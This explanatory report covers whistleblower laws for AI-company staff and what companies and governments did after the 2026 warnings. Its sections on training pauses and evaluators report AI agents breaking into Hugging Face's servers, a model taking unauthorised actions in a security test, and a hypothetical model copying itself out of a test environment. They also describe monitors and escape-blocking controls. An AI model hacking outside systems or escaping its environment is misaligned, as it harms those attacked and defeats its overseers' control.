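Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried almost every channel. In December 2023 he found what he believed was a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's image generator. He reported it to Microsoft, which told him to report it to OpenAI. He then posted an open letter on LinkedIn asking OpenAI's board to withdraw the model. Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down, and he did.

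In January 2024 Jones wrote to members of Congress and to Washington state's attorney general. OpenAI and Microsoft both replied that his technique had not bypassed their safety systems. In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices. This time he complained about what the image generator Copilot Designer would produce, including images of teenagers with assault rifles and sexualised images of women in violent scenes. He said he had spent three months urging Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards. He also objected that its Android app was rated suitable for all ages.

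CNBC reported on the letters and reproduced some of the images. Within days, Microsoft had blocked several of the prompts Jones had complained about. Microsoft said it was committed to addressing employees' concerns under its policies, and it may already have been working on the problem, but the timing suggests that it blocked the prompts because of the publicity, after three months of internal reports had not led it to do so. AIWI records that Jones still worked at Microsoft in March 2026.

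Anyone could type a prompt into Copilot Designer and see the result, so a reporter could check Jones's claim without confidential documents. Most people with concerns about unreleased models lack that advantage. But if Microsoft had dismissed Jones, he might have struggled to find a statute that covered his complaint, because a violent picture is usually legal and the rules the FTC enforces include no general protection for employees who report violations.

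### The gap between illegal and dangerous

The United States has no single whistleblower law for private companies. Congress has protected workers industry by industry, often after a disaster or scandal. Princeton CITP's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* lists laws for nuclear energy in 1978, airlines in 2000 and Wall Street in 2010. Most of these laws protect people who report violations of particular rules, and most state laws protect only people who report illegal acts.

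This limit makes some practical sense, because a court can more easily check whether a company broke a rule than whether it took too great a risk. It works reasonably well in aviation, where detailed safety rules make most dangerous practices illegal, such as skipping a required inspection. AI companies face few such rules, and until recently they could skip nearly any safety test without breaking the law.

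Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* notes that the Sarbanes-Oxley Act may protect employees of publicly traded companies when their disclosure concerns shareholder fraud or a breach of SEC rules. A Google or Meta employee might be protected for reporting that executives lied to investors about a safety test, but would not be for reporting that executives told investors the truth and released a dangerous model anyway.

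Lawmakers have two ways to protect employees who report dangers that existing law doesn't prohibit, and California has done some of both. They can protect reports of danger directly, as federal law has done since 1978 for federal employees who disclose a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. They can also impose safety duties on AI companies, so that neglecting a danger becomes illegal and existing whistleblower laws apply.

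### What California's SB 53 protects

SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, took effect on 1 January 2026. Its employee protections, which FindLaw reproduces, bar frontier developers from punishing a "covered employee" for reporting a violation of the law's AI safety duties, or a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. Developers cannot use contracts to prevent such reports. Covered employees may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem.

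Journalists and outside evaluators are not on that list, so this part of SB 53 does not protect the kind of disclosure at issue in OpenAI's dispute with Tomek Korbak over how he communicated with METR. Anything he reported to his managers might qualify for protection.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; committing a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or escaping the control of its developer or user.

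These thresholds exclude many serious risks. The attack on Hugging Face was the right kind of event, because AI agents carried it out without human direction. But to be protected, an engineer who had foreseen it would also have needed reason to expect enormous damage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently be too small, and that a model that killed hundreds of people in separate incidents might not count either. It warns that employees who cannot calculate the likely harm may keep quiet.

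A covered employee is someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Read broadly, this could include everyone who works on information security, since theft of a model's weights can be such an incident. A narrow reading might cover only the team that studies catastrophic risks. Jacob Coxon, who worked on pre-training at Anthropic, might not have qualified. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards.

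California's older whistleblower law covers other employees. It protects any employee who reports a legal violation, now including a violation of SB 53, to the government or a superior. For example, a salesperson can report that a large developer published a misleading statement about catastrophic risk or failed to follow its own safety framework. Contractors are generally excluded, although companies often hire them to test models.

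Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on any investigation. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but not with anyone the report accuses. This timetable is stricter than the one in OpenAI's policy for safety concerns.

#### Proving retaliation

An employee who sues has to show that a protected report probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons if the employee had never reported anything. Suppose a judge thinks it 60% likely that a report contributed to a dismissal, and 60% likely that the company would have dismissed the employee anyway. The employee wins, because 60% meets the employee's burden of proof but not the company's higher one.

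*Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes a dispute in which the limits of SB 53 could matter. OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Under SB 53, she would first have to show that her objections concerned a legal violation or a catastrophic risk, and a serious danger to children might not qualify as either.

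Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues, and can make it pay a successful employee's legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is a much weaker deterrent, at up to $10,000 per violation. A company must have more than $500 million in annual revenue to count as a large developer, so each fine would be less than 0.002% of its revenue.

Even when the law protects an employee's report, the report can achieve little. The Institute for Law & AI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when a company has broken no law, and that the state's emergency office receives companies' incident reports but has no clear power to make the companies change anything.

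### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union adopted a whistleblower directive in 2019. The AI Act extended the directive's protection, from 2 August 2026, to people who report breaches of the act. The act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks and to report serious incidents, so an employee who reveals that a company skipped a risk assessment is reporting a breach of law. The directive also covers conduct that complies with the wording of a rule but defeats its purpose. The European Commission's AI Office opened an anonymous reporting tool in November 2025, nine months before this protection applied.

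To qualify for whistleblower protection, employees in the EU need reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. They can report to their company or directly to an authority. If the employer then punishes them, it has to prove that it had another reason. Contractors, job applicants and people who help a whistleblower can also qualify.

Unlike the American laws, the EU directive sometimes protects disclosures to the press. According to the EU appendix to OpenAI's policy, it does so when an earlier report led to no appropriate action in time, when the danger to the public is imminent or manifest, or when the employee reasonably expects that involving an authority would lead to retaliation or the loss of evidence. An engineer in Dublin may therefore have a right to speak to a journalist that a colleague in San Francisco lacks.

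New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has no whistleblower section comparable to SB 53's. Staff there rely on the state's general whistleblower law, which already protects employees and independent contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a significant danger to even one person can be enough. Illinois's general law has covered similar dangers since 2025, independently of the state's new AI law, SB 315. The general laws also protect staff who report violations of the duties these two AI laws create. An employee in New York or Chicago may therefore have better protection in this respect than one in California, where most frontier AI companies have their headquarters.

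### The proposed federal law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill before the U.S. Congress, would cover AI workers throughout the country. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced it in May 2025 with co-sponsors from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, a member of Congress or a superior.

The bill covers violations of federal law connected with AI, security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI, and "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. It sets no minimum number of deaths. A whistleblower who suffered retaliation would complain to the Department of Labor and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. A whistleblower who won would get their job back,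 twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes legal costs. Employment contracts could not waive these rights or force the dispute into private arbitration.

The bill's wording is narrower than supporters often suggest when they describe it as protecting anyone who reports a serious danger. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, warn that an employee may have to show both that the danger existed and that the company responded badly. An engineer might report a faulty safeguard, and the company might set up a working group the next day. If it later dismissed the engineer, it could argue that it had responded appropriately and that the law did not apply. The bill's reasonable-belief standard would help the engineer, but nobody knows how courts would interpret a phrase that Gitau and colleagues say is new to federal whistleblower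 law.

They also found that the bill would not cover staff of independent organisations such as METR, who test a company's models without working for it. Courts once read the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in a similarly narrow way. By 2010, according to the senators who wrote its whistleblower section, the Labor Department had dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary of a listed company. Congress had to amend the law.

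Some of the other gaps concern the strongest pressures on AI researchers. For example, a company might dismiss an engineer who earns $400,000 a year and expects another $2 million in shares. After a year out of work, double the lost salary would be $800,000. The bill does not mention the unvested shares, and Gitau and colleagues say the case law on them is unsettled. The bill also does not explicitly forbid employers to retaliate through an employee's immigration status. Gitau and colleagues propose that it cover both, and that it add a fine of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue.

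The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons had offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. A third version is in the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), a discussion draft of a much larger AI law from Rep. Obernolte's office. In late August, Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the proposals.

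### Three concerns under the rules

The rules apply differently to different concerns, such as those in the three invented cases below. In the first, a test shows that a model can help someone make a biological weapon, and managers leave the result out of the published safety report. In the second, a company that promised in its safety framework to give outside evaluators four weeks with each new model gives them one week. In the third, an employee believes that building superintelligence will probably kill everyone but cannot point to a particular test, decision or failure.

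| | Hidden test result | Broken published commitment | General fear of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's policy | Covered as a safety concern, and possibly as misconduct | Covered; failure to follow its framework is a listed example | Covered if sincere and reasonable, but Compliance may find that leaders have already considered it |
| SB 53 and California's older law | Any employee of a large developer can report a misleading statement; covered employees can also report the danger | Any employee of a large developer can report it as a violation | Probably not covered, because the danger must be specific |
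| EU rules | Covered if it suggests a breach of the AI Act, such as a failure to assess or report a serious risk | Covered only if the broken promise also suggests a breach of the act | Probably not covered |
| Federal bill, if passed | Probably covered, if the company failed to respond appropriately | Covered only if it involves a danger, a security lapse or a breach of federal law | Probably not covered |

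The federal bill would not protect a report of the broken commitment alone, even though it may be the easiest of the three to prove. Princeton CITP therefore recommends that the bill also cover a company's failure to follow its own safety protocols. The Institute for Law & AI has warned against protecting whistleblowers only if the company broke its own safety protocols, because a company with a weak policy, or none, would then have little to fear from them. Covering broken commitments as well as dangers would avoid that problem, though it might encourage companies to commit to less.

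A general fear about AI fails as a whistleblower report, whether or not it is justified, because it gives an attorney general no document to request and no decision to examine. An employee who saw a model copy itself out of a test environment would have a much stronger case, since that is a specific event with records. Many of the public warnings of 2026, including most of what Coxon wrote, were general. Employees making general arguments have to rely mainly on ordinary political speech, such as petitions. A separate California law restricts employers from controlling their workers' political activities. It might protect someone who signs a petition, but it was not designed for disclosures about AI.

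### Frivolous reports and leaked secrets

One objection to broader protection is that employees will report trivial or imaginary dangers. Another is that someone who expects to lose their job for poor work could file a safety report and then call the dismissal retaliation. The company would have to prove its reasons to a demanding standard, and might prefer to pay a settlement. Gitau and colleagues propose presuming retaliation when punishment follows within 90 days of a report, which would help this employee as well as honest whistleblowers.

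Supporters answer that whistleblowers must reasonably believe what they report, and that OpenAI's policy and most whistleblower laws exclude claims the employee knows to be false. A company can also defend itself with records showing that the employee performed poorly before making the report. According to Sayidali and colleagues, federal whistleblower law has used the standard of a substantial and specific danger for decades, and courts have not required that a catastrophe occur before someone may speak.

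Weak reports are a bigger problem for some recipients than for others. If a company received 100 safety reports a year, spent three working days on each and found five serious problems, it would have spent 60 working days per problem. A frontier company could easily spare the staff for that. A state office with no AI specialists might not be able to tell which five reports mattered.

The Information reports that several developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, have lobbied against bills to protect whistleblowers, arguing that the bills could expose trade secrets. SB 53 and the federal bill limit this risk by protecting reports to officials and superiors, but not to the public. The federal bill also protects only "lawful" acts, so it would probably not protect someone who stole a model's weights to prove a point.

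Federal law already gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. This answers much of the companies' objection, because Congress has accepted that officials can receive such secrets. But this protection, too, depends on a suspected violation, so an engineer who gives an agency a secret test result about a lawful but dangerous model cannot be sure of immunity.

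The objection is strongest against protecting disclosures to the press. Gitau and colleagues would protect them when other reporting has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. Employees may misjudge whether these conditions are met, and nobody can retrieve a secret after a newspaper prints it. A law could reduce the risk by protecting only what an employee must disclose to give the warning. It would then protect an engineer who told a reporter that managers had hidden a dangerous test result, but not one who published the weapon instructions the model had produced.

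## What companies and governments did in response

Between July and December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training, promised to let in outside evaluators and tightened the controls on their agents, and members of Congress announced new bills. Employees had asked for some of this, but much of it might have happened even if they hadn't, because during the same months Hugging Face was attacked, AI progress sped up and resentment of AI companies grew.

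### A test of influence

A warning probably influenced a decision if work on the decision began after the warning, the decision-makers cited the warning, and no other cause would have been enough to produce the decision at about the same time.

Each condition can mislead by itself. Many things that follow a famous resignation have nothing to do with it. An executive may cite a popular petition to justify a plan he already had, or avoid mentioning a critic who embarrassed him. The most important question is whether another cause would have been enough. It is also the hardest to answer, because nobody can observe what a company would have done if its employees had kept quiet.

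Two older cases are fairly easy to classify as responses to criticism. Google gave up Project Maven after its staff objected to that specific contract, and it had no obvious commercial reason to do so. OpenAI dropped its harshest terms for departing employees within about a week of Vox's article on them. The decisions of 2026 are harder to classify.

### The training pauses

OpenAI paused some of its training for two weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. In one incident, its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute. According to Anthropic, the model kept treating its surroundings as a simulation even after it saw evidence that it was connected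 to the live internet.

Some people in the industry credited the employees' petition for the pauses. Roon, a popular commentator on X who is widely believed to work at OpenAI, asked whether they were a "Pacing the frontier success story".

The timing makes it unlikely that the petition caused OpenAI's pause. By 30 July, two days after the petition appeared, Axios had reported Sam Altman's statement that the breach had forced the company to pause training. The breach alone would have been reason enough, since a company should hesitate to train more agents when it doesn't yet know why its existing ones attacked someone else's servers. The petition and the pauses came close together largely because the same incident prompted both.

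Anthropic announced its pause a month later and gave the incidents as the reason. It mentioned the petition in the same post, but while discussing future coordination between companies.

Both companies also changed their controls. OpenAI's new monitoring tools alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and pause the model automatically if nobody resolves the alert in that time. Anthropic cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and built a tool that blocks apparent attempts to escape a test environment. It had already started moving about 150 product engineers to security work in April, three months before the petition.

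Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step. He wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier" instead of decisions that each company makes when something goes wrong.

### The promise to outside evaluators

By 12 September, days after Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, Dario Amodei and Altman had both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team such as METR's "ongoing, employee-like access". The team would check whether the company followed its own safety rules, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. He compared its members to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

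Amodei wrote that two things had convinced him to slow down. AI had advanced drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI now helps to build AI, and the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of agents might do. Neither was a warning from an employee. But he also adopted the petition's phrase, "pacing the frontier", and the employees' influence on him is hard to measure because he had signed the petition himself. Coxon's resignation may have hastened the essay, though Anthropic had already said at the start of the month that it would soon explain how it would contribute to pacing.

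Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Altman was responding to Anthropic's pledge. If so, any influence employees had on OpenAI's promise came partly through a competitor. Amodei (2026) later wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that he encourages this by asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic. He says those companies become much more interested in the practice after a few recruits have done so. He has a motive to believe this, since it is part of his case for running a frontier company at all. If he is right, researchers can influence a company just by declining its job offer and explaining why.

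#### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

Within a week of the two pledges, critics listed conditions for the evaluators' work in a letter backed by Geoffrey Hinton, according to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026).

The programme that OpenAI announced in November gives outsiders a good deal of access. Depending on their task, they can see source code, training data, monitoring systems and versions of a model saved during training. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. A team of six will spend four months on site studying whether models try to subvert their developers' controls, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether the company's alignment tests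 capture behaviour such as deception. Goodfire will examine the models' internal workings, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

Employees can talk to their colleagues, but Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seemed to be allowed to speak to staff, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An employee with a concern about a model therefore can't raise it confidentially with the evaluators.

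Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. However, OpenAI may remove confidential material from the reports but not findings that are merely unfavourable, and Apollo may tell readers if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

OpenAI answered that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It presented the programme as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which also called for embedded evaluators. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. OpenAI has partly kept that pledge, since outsiders are now inside the company, but they do not have the same access as employees.

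### Anthropic's training delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment. Amodei said that the delay was mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, and that no incident had prompted it.

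Employees may well have influenced this decision not to train a new frontier model yet. Madison Mills reported in November that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to train new frontier models at all. But since September Amodei had worried publicly about the speed of progress, and his concern alone could have led to the decision.

People also disagree about how much the delay achieves. Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Daniel Kokotajlo now directs, calculated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the true figure is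 slightly higher.

The estimate is so low because Anthropic's other research continues. Staff can keep improving their methods in December and use the improvements in January, so the next model starts later but with better methods. Both judgements can be right, since a delay may lose a company much of its lead and still give everyone else very little extra time. If better security prevents someone from stealing the weights, the six weeks will have been worthwhile even if they barely slow progress.

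Anthropic also announced a waiting period, which may matter more. After training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment. Lifland estimates that if the wait continued while AI took over AI research, it would postpone full automation of that research by about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 14-day wait would postpone superintelligence by 37 days. It used the AI Futures Project's own forecasting model, so it does not independently confirm Lifland's estimate. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly less capable.

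In September Amodei had written that "an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, but these measures would provide weeks. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares Anthropic to a driver in thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 km/h to 85. Lifland calls the measures a step in the right direction but wants companies to pause AI research while governments negotiate an international slowdown.

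### Congress and New York City

Politicians responded quickly to Coxon's resignation. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote that he would soon introduce legislation to ban superintelligence and pause AI development, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic researcher's resignation sparks broad AI safety discussion* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan said it was "past time for Congress to get off the sidelines", but she had introduced a bill on advanced models before Coxon resigned. A week later, Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) quoted Senator Chris Van Hollen's call to "pump the brakes" until the country has rules.

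Senators Ted Cruz, Amy Klobuchar and John Thune backed a bill that would let federal regulators demand safety tests and block any model that poses a catastrophic risk. The News International's *Anthropic insider's viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits Coxon's post with bringing them together after years of failed efforts. Cruz was an unlikely sponsor because he had tried to stop states from regulating AI and lost 99 to 1.

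The article appeared within days of the resignation. Senators from both parties rarely agree on a technical bill that fast, so they had probably started earlier. Coxon may have affected when they announced the bill more than whether they wrote it. The News International also argues that Congress ignored earlier insiders such as Hinton and Jan Leike but listened to Coxon because Evan Hubinger confirmed what he said. Hubinger's confirmation may have helped, but the earlier insiders also spoke before any AI agents had attacked another company's servers.

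In one recent Congress, members introduced more than 150 AI bills, and none became law. By October 2026, much of the argument concerned a draft bill that Anthropic had circulated, under which the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, was unsure it was better than no bill. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a broader government power to block both releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. He was still outlining possible legislation at that point, and Congress had not enacted any of these proposals.

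New York City Council speaker Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward, asked former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to testify on 5 October alongside representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. The council was considering a bill to give whistleblowers a share of any fines resulting from their reports, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026). Other bills would let people harmed by AI sue its developers in some circumstances and require outside checks before companies deploy certain systems in the city.

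Coxon's resignation clearly influenced the choice of witnesses, but it is a weaker explanation for why the companies took part. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed only after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them. The council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not replied.

### Federal inquiries and state laws

In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law, CBS News reported. The commission reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Axios reported that the commission later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and from people at other AI companies. The commission already has power over unfair and deceptive practices, so it could act without new legislation.

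The inquiry began in the summer, so that summer's incidents are a more likely cause than Coxon's resignation in September. Employees' statements could still serve as evidence for the commission, for example if staff were telling managers that a product was unsafe while the company told customers it was safe.

After Coxon's thread, the investor Azeem Azhar wrote that an honest company would include the danger in its filing to investors. Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale did warn that AI may pose "existential risks to humanity", according to a headline in The Straits Times. This was another apparent success for the critics, but the filing would probably have contained some such warning even if Coxon had stayed, because American companies must tell investors about serious risks.

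The strongest American rules come from three states, all of which had acted before Coxon resigned. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act requires such reports within 72 hours and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. Illinois's SB 315 adds annual independent audits, which no other state requires.

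Employees had some part in California's SB 53. More than a hundred had supported its vetoed predecessor, SB 1047. AIWI credits Kokotajlo and the "Right to Warn" letter with influencing SB 53. This claim is most believable for the law's whistleblower sections, since the letter's signatories had asked for such protections but not for published frameworks or incident reports.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Relation to the warnings |
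|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Followed the employees' letters of 2024 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027 | Signed in December 2025, before the 2026 petition |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Enacted; takes effect in January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Signed in July 2026, before Coxon resigned |
| Federal Trade Commission inquiry | Under way | Probably began before Coxon resigned |
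| Cruz, Klobuchar and Thune's bill | Proposed | Became news within days of the resignation |
| Sanders's ban on superintelligence | Promised in September | Announced in response to the resignation |
| New York City bills | Proposed | Coxon invited to testify |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Stalled; still in committee in July 2026 | Introduced in May 2025 |
| California's SB 1047 | Vetoed in September 2024 | Over 100 current and former employees supported it |

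### How often whistleblowers succeed

AIWI studied six named whistleblower cases and found that all six affected the company concerned, but only two directly influenced new legislation.

AIWI found at least 70 cases and published the 22 that concerned AI safety or the frontier companies. The 100% figure excludes the 16 anonymous cases. AIWI invited the whistleblowers, but not the companies, to comment on drafts.

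It also defines an effect on the company very broadly, counting greater public or regulatory scrutiny as well as product changes. Newspaper coverage is public scrutiny almost by definition, so a list of well-known cases could hardly have scored much below 100%. The table applies the test of influence to the more specific outcomes.

| Whistleblower | Outcome that AIWI lists | Other possible causes |
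|---|---|---|
| Jack Poulson, Google | Google dropped its censored search engine | About 1,400 colleagues had also protested |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Changes to internal policy and structure | More than 2,600 colleagues had signed a protest letter |
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | Influence on EU and British internet safety laws | Both laws already existed in draft |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Recall of 2 million cars | US regulators had been investigating Tesla's Autopilot since 2021 |
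| Shane Jones, Microsoft | Changes to the image generator | Press coverage, which Jones's letters had prompted |
| Daniel Kokotajlo and "Right to Warn" | Influence on SB 53 | SB 1047 had also included whistleblower protections |

Jones has the strongest claim to have influenced the response, because the changes came within days and no other cause is known. Haugen's claim to have influenced the introduction of legislation is weaker. The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020 and the British government published its draft Online Safety Bill in May 2021, both before Haugen disclosed Facebook's internal research that autumn. She gave evidence to European and British lawmakers and may have changed what the final laws contained.

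Studying only publicly known cases also makes whistleblowing look more effective than it is. Suppose 1,000 employees each raise a concern, and their companies act on 100 of the concerns. Reporters learn about 30 of those 100, because a recall or a cancelled product makes news, but only 10 of the other 900. The success rate would then be 75% among the 40 public cases, but 10% among all 1,000.

The list also misses some successes, because a problem rarely becomes public when a manager fixes it promptly after an engineer reports it. This affects another of AIWI's findings, that employees usually go to outsiders after internal channels fail. The list cannot show how often those channels work.

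Six cases would be too few even without these problems. If 60% of all whistleblowers had an effect, a random sample of six would show six successes about one time in 20. A better estimate would need records of every concern employees raised, including those that had no effect. The quarterly reports to directors that SB 53 requires would help, but developers do not have to publish them.
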